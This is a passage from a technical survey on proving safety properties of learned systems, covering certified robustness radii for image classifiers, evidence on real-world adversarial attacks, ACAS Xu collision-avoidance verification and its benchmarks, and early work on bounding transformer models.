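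Recent work applies the model to new systems and uses it alongside other safety criteria. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Network delay would presumably lengthen the response time. In the example, each extra tenth of a second adds 5.5 metres to the safe distance, so a delay of 0.3 seconds would add about 17 metres.

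*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that generates dangerous situations for a self-driving car and then checks whether the car should have avoided the crash. The testers keep the other vehicle's movements fixed and replace the tested car's reaction with that of a reference driver. Their main reference is a model linked to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It brakes gradually as the danger grows, which they consider closer to human driving than a rule that classifies situations only as safe or unsafe. They use RSS as a supplementary check alongside a third model, to see whether the verdict depends on how they define a careful driver.

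## Certified robustness radii and the changes real attackers make

Mobileye's researchers could write down what a safe following distance is, but nobody has written down what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that an image classifier recognises cats. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks, which compute a score for each class through layers of weighted sums and learn the weights from labelled examples. Researchers instead prove the more modest property that small changes to an image do not change the class it is assigned.

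In 2013, researchers discovered that changes too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Inputs designed to cause such mistakes are called adversarial examples. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes an image of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds faint noise, and a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting".

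A certificate of radius r for an input x establishes that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where F(x) is the classifier's answer and the norm ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change. The inputs within distance r of x form a norm ball, and the certified radius is the largest r that the method can prove. To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one number. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the sum norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.

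Testing cannot replace the certificate, because an attack can miss a misclassified input that exists. An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to favor a wrong class over the right one, and take many small steps in that direction. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran such an attack on a picture of a handwritten eight, with 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, and the network still read an eight. An exhaustive search then found a version that the network read as a two, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.1.

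### Bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. Suppose a layer computes weighted sums with weights W and constants b. Intervals with centres μ and half-widths h then become

new centres = W·μ + b
new half-widths = |W|·h

where |W| means the weights without their minus signs. Most networks next apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, and the method applies it to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, the image earns a certificate if the lowest possible score of its class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

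Suppose, for example, that a tiny network has two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5, each of which may change by up to 0.1. The first layer computes their difference and their sum. The difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the sum between 1.3 and 1.7, and ReLU leaves both unchanged because they are positive. The score for "cat" is the difference plus the sum, and the score for "dog" is the sum. The cat score lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and the dog score between 1.3 and 1.7. These intervals overlap, so the method cannot certify the prediction.

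Yet the cat always wins in this example, because its score exceeds the dog's by the difference, which is at least 0.3. The intervals lose this connection, so they allow the sum to be low in one score and high in the other at once. Gowal and colleagues reduced the problem by bounding the gap between two scores directly instead of each score separately. In the example, this raises the certified change from about 0.08 to 0.25, the true limit. In a deep network, the intervals also lose information this way at earlier layers, and the loss accumulates.

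A complete verifier recovers the loss by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU unit whose input might be positive or negative gives two cases, and once every unit is settled, the network is a weighted sum that a solver can handle exactly. A hundred unsettled units can give 2^100 cases, so these tools use bounds to discard whole groups at once. Still, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers cannot, within a reasonable time, certify networks trained only to resist attacks.

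Researchers therefore adapt the network to the verifier by computing the bounds during training and penalising the network when they permit a wrong answer. This favours weights that keep the bounds narrow. Gowal and colleagues did this with about as much computation as running the network twice. According to De Palma, such networks are easy to verify but noticeably less accurate on ordinary images, and mixing the bounds with adversarial examples during training has reduced this loss of accuracy without removing it.

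An annual competition compares the speed and scalability of neural network verifiers by giving every tool the same networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year's round. A tool can win whether or not the properties it verifies exclude a hazard.

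### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids reasoning about the inside of the network. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, asks the original network about every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every number of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the network gives the winning answer on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any alteration with Euclidean norm below

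r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The two-class radius formula still holds with more classes, but a more general version gives a larger radius when the votes against the winning class are spread over several other classes.

The proof considers the worst network that fits the known facts. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. All anyone knows is that a fraction p of the original cloud receives answer A. The network that would lose the most votes for A divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and answers A on the side the cloud is leaving. After the shift, the share of A is

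Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above half exactly while ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Every other network with the same p does at least as well. The proof uses nothing about the network's size or structure, which is why smoothing gave the first certificates for full-size photographs.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to find a value that p very probably exceeds. The procedure abstains if that value is one half or less. Each certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, so a service that issued a million a day might average up to 1,000 wrong ones a day.

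Reducing that risk takes fairly little extra computation. When all n copies agree, α^(1/n) is a lower bound on p with error probability α, so the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. Reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes three times as many copies. The same formula limits the radius. With 100,000 copies and an α of 0.001, the lower bound on p is at most about 0.99993 and r is at most about 3.8σ, even for a network that gives the same answer everywhere.

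In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph. They used far fewer noisy copies of the photograph for everyday predictions, so an attacker inside the certified radius can make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote among those copies close to half. The attacker can't make it return the wrong class, except by rare sampling error.

### How small the certified changes are

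With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is 388. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each number can move by 1.16/388, or about 0.003. That is less than one level in an ordinary image file, which stores each number in 256 levels about 0.004 apart.

The table gives the norms of some other changes to the same image.

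| Change | Euclidean norm | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| every number moves by one level | 1.52 | 1.3 |
| one black pixel turns white | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| a sharp black-and-white edge, as tall as the image, moves sideways by one pixel | 25.9 | 22 |
| a black square of 50 × 50 pixels turns white | 86.6 | 74 |

All four changes are outside the norm ball, so the theorem does not apply to them, though the classifier may still answer correctly. To cover the single white pixel, the network would have to give the same answer on 99.97 percent of the noisy copies. The noise has a norm of about 194, much larger than any of these changes, but its direction is random, while an attacker chooses the direction of a change.

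### Certified accuracy since 2018

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves at least the stated radius. The results below use the common image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

| Year and method | Images | Permitted change | Certified accuracy |
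|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, bound propagation (Gowal and colleagues) | MNIST | each number by 0.1 | 97.8% |
| | MNIST | each number by 0.3 | 92.0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | each number by 8/255 | 32.0% |
| | ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 | each number by 1/255 | 6.1% |
| 2019, smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | Euclidean norm 0.5 | 49% |
| | ImageNet | Euclidean norm 1.0 | 37% |
| | ImageNet | Euclidean norm 3.0 | 12% |
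| 2020, smoothing with uniform noise | CIFAR-10 | sum norm 0.5 | 69.8% |
| | CIFAR-10 | sum norm 3.0 | 29.2% |
| 2026, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | sum norm 0.5 | 84.3% |
| | CIFAR-10 | sum norm 3.0 | 76.1% |

Certifying larger radii also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The smoothed classifier with 49 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5 got 67 percent of unaltered photographs right, and the one that Cohen and colleagues used for radius 3.0 got 44 percent. A high noise level obscures the image as well as the attack. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to reduce this loss by varying the noise level between inputs.

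The 2020 and 2026 figures both come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). If they are sound, the improvement is very large, because turning one black pixel white takes a sum norm of 3.0. But the method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. A radius calculated this way is proven for the real network only if the analysis also bounds the approximation error. An assessor would need to check that before comparing these figures with Cohen's.

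Progress with exact verifiers has been slower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests a seven-layer network at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues used the same radii in 2018, and the paper calls them standard in recent work. De Palma describes the gap between certified robustness and the robustness that attacks measure as "ever-present". Weak proofs and weak attacks may both contribute to that gap, because certified accuracy can only understate the true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack can only overstate it.

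### Rounding

The proofs usually treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Standard 32-bit arithmetic, for example, rounds 16,777,216.4 to 16,777,216. A network that adds 16,777,216 to an input x in one layer and subtracts it in the next should return x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0 for every x from 0 to 1. If this result is the score for "cat" and the score for "dog" is always 0.2, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic will certify "cat" for every x between 0.3 and 0.5, but the running program will answer "dog".

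*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) both describe attacks that exploit rounding errors in certified classifiers. These errors are tiny in an ordinary network, so an attacker has to look near the edge of the certified region, where the gap between two scores may be almost zero. Such an attack disproves the certificate but may add little danger, since an attacker who can make a change of norm 1.159 can probably make one of 1.161. A trap planted by the network's supplier, like the one above, is more serious because it can make the network's certificates wrong everywhere.

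This is the same kind of fault as the missing limit on a field's width in CompCert's PowerPC model, because in both cases the theorem described a machine slightly different from the real one. Verifiers that use intervals can fix it by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Research on the problem has continued, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses it for certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

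### What attackers can change

More than fifty papers had assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly, within a norm ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and could not find a compelling example.

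Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can try to get past software that recognises the broadcast by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer who sends advertisements as images makes them from scratch, so there is no original image from which to measure a distance. Someone with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

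Many papers used the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Researchers had done this with large, visible stickers. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that it is easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that wind sometimes knocks signs down too. A car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. They were not convinced that anyone should want a sign detector that resists tiny changes if it is worse at recognising ordinary signs.

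Changes that nobody would notice can also fall outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues note that moving a whole picture by one pixel is a large change in any of the usual norms, and the moving edge in the table above shows how large. For text, researchers must first decide which changes count as small, because rewording a message replaces whole words.

In the terms used for Warsaw, "the attacker changes the image by no more than r" is an environment assumption. Unlike a gust of wind, an attacker can choose whether it holds. If the easiest successful attack changes the image by more than r, the assumption fails whenever somebody attacks, and the bound on the probability of the hazard is useless in those cases.

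### Evidence from real incidents

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. The researchers report that most of these were unlike anything in the training data, and when they looked closely at a few of the others, they found decades-old tricks.

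In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. An attacker in a hurry might therefore prefer the method that needs more attempts, although researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of attempts.

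The phishing sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss any gradient attack that left the detector confident and wrong. Incident databases have a similar weakness, since people can report only what they notice. The group acknowledged this, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later papers agree, though partly by citing this work. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases, many from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. A recurring problem was that academics had carried out the attack without malice. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence of documented cases" in which gradient-based adversarial examples caused harm in a working system. *A No-Defense Defense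 Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection software, whose models outsiders can neither see nor freely query, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the evidence.

This is fair evidence that small gradient-based changes have not been the main threat to image classifiers, spam filters and phishing detectors. It is weaker evidence about future threats, because attackers choose easy methods and could turn to gradients if those methods stopped working or if software made gradient attacks easy too.

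### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate also does not show that the classifier's answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If an attacker has already got a spam image classified as harmless, a certificate may show that small changes to the image won't alter that classification. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets a certificate for every input. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the radius within which a smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer.

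Certified accuracy avoids this problem in the laboratory because testers know the right labels and count only correct answers. A deployed system has no labels, so its operator sees the same kind of certificate for a clean image and for a manipulated one. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker work out how far an input must change before the answer can flip, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted people. They also fear that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other protection.

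### What certificates are good for

Mangal and colleagues concede that organisations rarely use certified defences and that it is unclear what the research has achieved in practice. Their main argument for continuing is that certificates end a long cycle in which researchers published defences that survived the known attacks and others then broke them. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that turned out to be weaker than first reported. A sound certificate removes the need to search for stronger attacks within its norm ball.

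They also regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement. Nobody can define precisely which images look alike to a person, but anyone can state and check a norm ball, and most images within a small enough ball do look the same. Someone who wants a classifier to withstand stickers presumably also wants it to withstand invisible changes. That makes the certified property necessary, but a proof for changes up to norm 1.16 gives no assurance about a sticker that changes the image by 74 times as much.

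The two sides are closer on how to use certificates. Mangal and colleagues describe classifiers that check each input as it arrives and decline to answer if the certificate fails. Cullen and colleagues think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable signal a user can act on at present. A system can therefore send images without certificates to a person for review, if someone has time to look. An attacker may be able to overwhelm the reviewers by sending many images that fail the check.

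*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that use other kinds of noise to certify differently shaped regions of input changes. It also describes results showing the limits of smoothing.

Voting can certify a classifier against stickers. Suppose a network classifies an image 224 times, each time using only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide that starts at a different column and wraps around at the edge. A sticker 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever is printed on it. Each of those strips can move one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, so the sticker cannot change the result if the winner leads by more than 100 votes. The proof covers only one sticker of at most that width. Two such stickers could touch 100 strips, so the winner would need a lead of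 more than 200 votes out of 224.

Rotation is easier in one respect, because a single number, the angle, describes it. Cohen's theorem applies to any function, so one can add random noise to the angle instead of the pixels. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 99 percent agreement, the formula gives a certified rotation of about 23 degrees. The argument requires that rotating an image twice give the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. This is only approximately true for digital images, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels and loses the corners. A sound proof must also bound that error. Even then, the proof covers only rotation, and an attacker could also crop the image.

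## ACAS Xu: properties chosen so that a solver could check them

Keeping aircraft apart can be defined exactly, unlike recognising cats. A near mid-air collision happens when two aircraft are within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Collision avoidance therefore seems well suited to proofs about neural networks, and since 2017 researchers have tested their verifiers on one prototype system. Most of the properties they checked did not require the aircraft to stay apart.

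The prototype belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to the system that airliners must carry today. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its developers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The size worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

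ACAS Xu uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, called the intruder, along with the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

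### Three of the ten properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks with their own solver. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to networks with ReLU units. It lets trial values break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. The group acknowledged that the results fell short of strict proofs because the solver used rounded arithmetic.

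Here are three of the properties in full:

| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 250 to 400 ft |
| Direction of the intruder | any | within 0.06 radians of straight ahead | 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | any | at least 3.10 radians (almost opposite) | within 0.005 radians of opposite |
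| Own speed | at least 1,145 ft/s | at least 980 ft/s | 100 to 400 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 ft/s | at least 960 ft/s | 0 to 400 ft/s |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "clear of conflict" does not win | "strong right" wins |
| Result | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | proved for all 42 tested | proved for the 1 tested |
| Total time for the proofs | 110 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours |

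None of these properties does much to rule out a near mid-air collision. Property 1 concerns an almost stationary intruder 17 kilometres away. It limits one score but doesn't determine which advisory gets the best score. At worst, a violation could suggest an unnecessary turn.

Property 3 applies too late for the network's advice to matter, though it seems closer to the hazard. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves an aircraft less than 30 feet sideways. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, they will come within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. If they will not reach the same altitude for another five seconds, they will have passed each other by then.

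Property 5 applies only to the network for aircraft at the same altitude, and only when they are at most 400 feet apart, so by the definition above, the near mid-air collision has already happened. A strong right turn might still prevent the aircraft from touching.

The group chose the properties itself. Two of its members, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on compressing the table. They wanted to confirm that the networks don't advise unnecessary turns, that they give consistent advice in similar situations, and that they don't advise strong turns when the aircraft are far from sharing an altitude. A chart of the advice for a head-on encounter showed tidy regions, but it was based on a finite sample, and wrong advice between the sampled points could lead to a collision.

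These are sensible things to check, but the solver also limited which properties the group could check. Reluplex accepts linear inequalities about a network's inputs and outputs. A collision develops over many seconds. During that time, the system runs a network every second, each advisory affects which network runs next, and the aircraft fly curves described by sines and cosines. Even without the curves, checking a one-minute encounter would mean chaining 60 networks with 18,000 ReLU units in total, and a single 300-unit network could take hours to check. Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether following the advice avoids collisions.

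Two of the other properties failed. One of them, Property 2, requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The group later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which means the fault was in the property.

Property 8 requires that, when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network outputs either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and its output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the group planned to retrain the network.

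### Checking the network and the aircraft together

An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network, while a closed-loop property concerns the repeated cycle in which the network issues an advisory and the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop never leads to a near mid-air collision.

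The analysis assumes ideal conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. These assumptions rule out other causes, so any failure comes from the advice itself. A real system has to cope with much harder conditions.

Their method works backwards from the hazard. They divided the states in which the aircraft are too close into 1,267,200 small pieces. For each piece, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advice that leads to the hazard. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier position remained, that piece was unreachable. If the search reached a position where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, too far for the system to be active,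 they had found an encounter that begins safely and ends in the hazard.

To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. A successful proof would therefore apply only to a system that includes this rounding, but a failed proof gives an encounter that can be replayed without the rounding.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also failed when Bak and Tran replayed it. In one case, a fast intruder approached from behind. The protected aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised a turn that took it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which are the same direction,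 and Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the failure.

Katz and colleagues had proved Property 3 for these same networks, and that proof may well be correct. Verification did not rule out the hazard because none of the ten properties required the aircraft to stay apart.

Random simulation would have found some of the failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the altitudes converging. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 near collisions each, and the converging batches averaged 0.07. In the same-altitude failures found this way, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but their backward search found a same-altitude failure at 882 feet per second. The simulations drew speeds and positions evenly from the whole operating range, so these numbers do not measure how often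 the failures would occur in real traffic.

A proof did succeed for protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres an hour, faster than airliners cruise, and there was another unsafe encounter just below that speed, at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 feet per second cross the danger zone in half a second, so the proof does not strictly rule out a near collision between checks. Bak and Tran point to known methods for extending the analysis to continuous time.

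The result depends heavily on the assumed speeds. An earlier closed-loop analysis had proved a similar but simpler system safe with the aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran's method also proved the 45 networks safe at those speeds, with rounding, in about a minute.

### Starting from the near collision

Two years before Reluplex, a different group, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), had started from the hazard. For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they worked with the developers of the airliner version, which tells pilots to climb or descend. This version still used tables, one with 698,819 points and another with 38,053,125.

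For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds of the two aircraft for which following the advisory avoids a near collision. They could not prove that near collisions never happen, because no advice can save two aircraft that are already too close to manoeuvre.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and approaching each other at 1,500 feet per second, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches the advised rate of 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, having risen 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet of the required 100. By then the aircraft have closed about 8,300 feet and must still be 500 feet apart, so the advice is safe only if the intruder was more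 than about 8,800 feet away. In the model, the pilot may take 5 seconds to react, which adds at least another 7,500 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near collision occurs if the encounter starts in a safe region and every new advisory is safe when the system issues it. They then compared the safe regions with the advice in the ACAS X table. Parts of the table were provably safe. Elsewhere they found advice that could lead to a near collision, and they reported these counterexamples to the developers.

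A counterexample here may not lead to a near collision, because the analysis rejects any advisory that is not safe indefinitely, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. An advisory that passes may still be unsafe, because the proof assumes perfect measurements and aircraft that do not turn, and the comparison leaves out corrections that the system makes in flight, for example near the ground. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later extended the proof to intruders that manoeuvre.

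Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with these safe regions. Researchers later did so by approximating the regions with linear inequalities that Reluplex could handle. They found thousands of unsafe answers in networks trained on a simplified collision-avoidance policy.

### From property to benchmark

The ten properties nevertheless became a standard test. The annual verification competition VNN-COMP still uses them, and Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 edition lists 186 ACAS Xu problems. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved Property 1, whereas the competition now allows 116 seconds per problem.

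The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. Sorted by what they ask a verifier to prove, they look like this:

| What the benchmark checks | Number |
|---|---|
| a classifier or detector gives the right answer despite limited changes to its input | 11 |
| the output of a single network run meets some other condition (includes ACAS Xu) | 6 |
| artificial problems, or harder versions of old ones, for testing verifiers | 4 |
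| how a controlled system behaves over time | 2 |
| no description available yet | 7 |

Only one of the 23 described benchmarks, cersyve, has a clearly stated hazard. It contains control tasks in which the system must never enter forbidden states. A small network, the certificate, marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that no marked state is forbidden and that every step from a marked state leads to a marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state never reaches a forbidden one. cersyve supplied 12 of the competition's 3,618 problems.

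A more generous count reaches three, including LSNC-ReLU and ml4acopf. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a drone controller is stable, but uses a neural network to approximate the drone's motion. ml4acopf tests whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within limits such as line capacity, for small changes around one known pattern of demand. One of the seven benchmarks without a description concerns adaptive cruise control and might be a fourth.

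### Looking where checking is easy

The 2026 report gives some support to critics who say that researchers choose problems to suit their tools. For one computer systems benchmark, the designers replaced a tree of networks with a single larger network because verifiers could not conveniently handle the step that chooses between networks. For the Vision Transformer image benchmark, the designers made the networks shallower and narrower, then removed problems that were too easy for an existing verification method.

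VNN-COMP checks Property 2 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, so a tool earns ten points for finding a violation that Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable, the same as for settling any other problem. It earns nothing for finding one of Bak and Tran's near collisions, which lie outside the competition's format.

Later papers also describe the results more generously. Katz and colleagues wrote of "realistic properties", while *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls the same results "safety properties". *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cites them as a sign that the method could verify real-world networks, four years after Bak and Tran reported unsafe encounters.

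The defence of partial properties is that they find real mistakes and give researchers a reason to build tools that can later do more. Property 8 exposed a disagreement with the table, although simulations had already shown signs of it. Cersyve is better evidence because it combines the controller, the system's motion and the certificate into one network, which lets tools built for single-network questions check a hazard. A version of the competition's specification language introduced in 2026 can express properties that involve several networks and non-linear arithmetic. ACAS Xu also gave Bak and Tran public networks to study, so their result partly depends on the benchmark's popularity.

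However, they found the near collisions just by running the networks many times, which does not require a neural network verifier. Building verifiers has also become easier. Bak and a colleague entered VNN-COMP 2026 with a verifier written over two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it came second of thirteen. If a good verifier takes two months, the need to develop tools is a weaker reason for working on easy properties.

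A partial property's usefulness depends more on whether a theorem connects it to the hazard than on its size. Jeannin and colleagues checked the ACAS X table one entry at a time, which is as local as any check in VNN-COMP, but they also proved that, under their assumptions, safe entries together guarantee an encounter without a near collision. The two conditions in cersyve work the same way. Nobody has shown that networks satisfying the ten ACAS Xu properties keep aircraft apart, and Bak and Tran's encounters suggest that this cannot be proved.

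A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers closed loops. Its 2026 category for systems controlled by neural networks had 12 benchmarks (Sasaki et al., 2026). Four tools took part, compared with thirteen at VNN-COMP, and one tool, CORA, entered both competitions.

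## What has been proved about transformer language models

The networks behind chatbots have billions of weights, far more than the ACAS Xu networks, and they accept text of almost any length. They are transformers, which, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, repeatedly multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. These multiplications cause much of the difficulty in proving anything about a language model.

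### Why bounds on a transformer are loose

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads let a token draw on other tokens. From every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To score token j for token i, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, number by number, and adds up the results. The softmax function turns the scores s into weights that add up to 1:

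weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these weights. A small conventional network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the transformer scores every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To write text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

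Suppose changing one word can move a number t anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a query equals 1 + t while a key equals 1 − t. Their product is 1 − t², which stays between 0.75 and 1. Interval bound propagation tracks only each factor's range, 0.5 to 1.5, so it bounds the product between 0.25 and 2.25. If the only other token has a fixed score of 1, the true attention weight lies between 0.44 and 0.50, but the computed bounds are 0.32 and 0.78. The head then multiplies this weight by a value that also varies, and the next layer starts from the widened ranges.

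### Unchanged answers under small changes

Researchers have carried the certified radius over to text. They let a word's embedding move anywhere within a distance ε and try to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same. In 2020 Shi and colleagues tightened the bounds by enclosing each product between two planes. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives

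q·k ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

The right-hand side still shows how q and k depend on the input. In the example it equals 1.25 + t, which lowers the upper bound on the score from 2.25 to 1.75.

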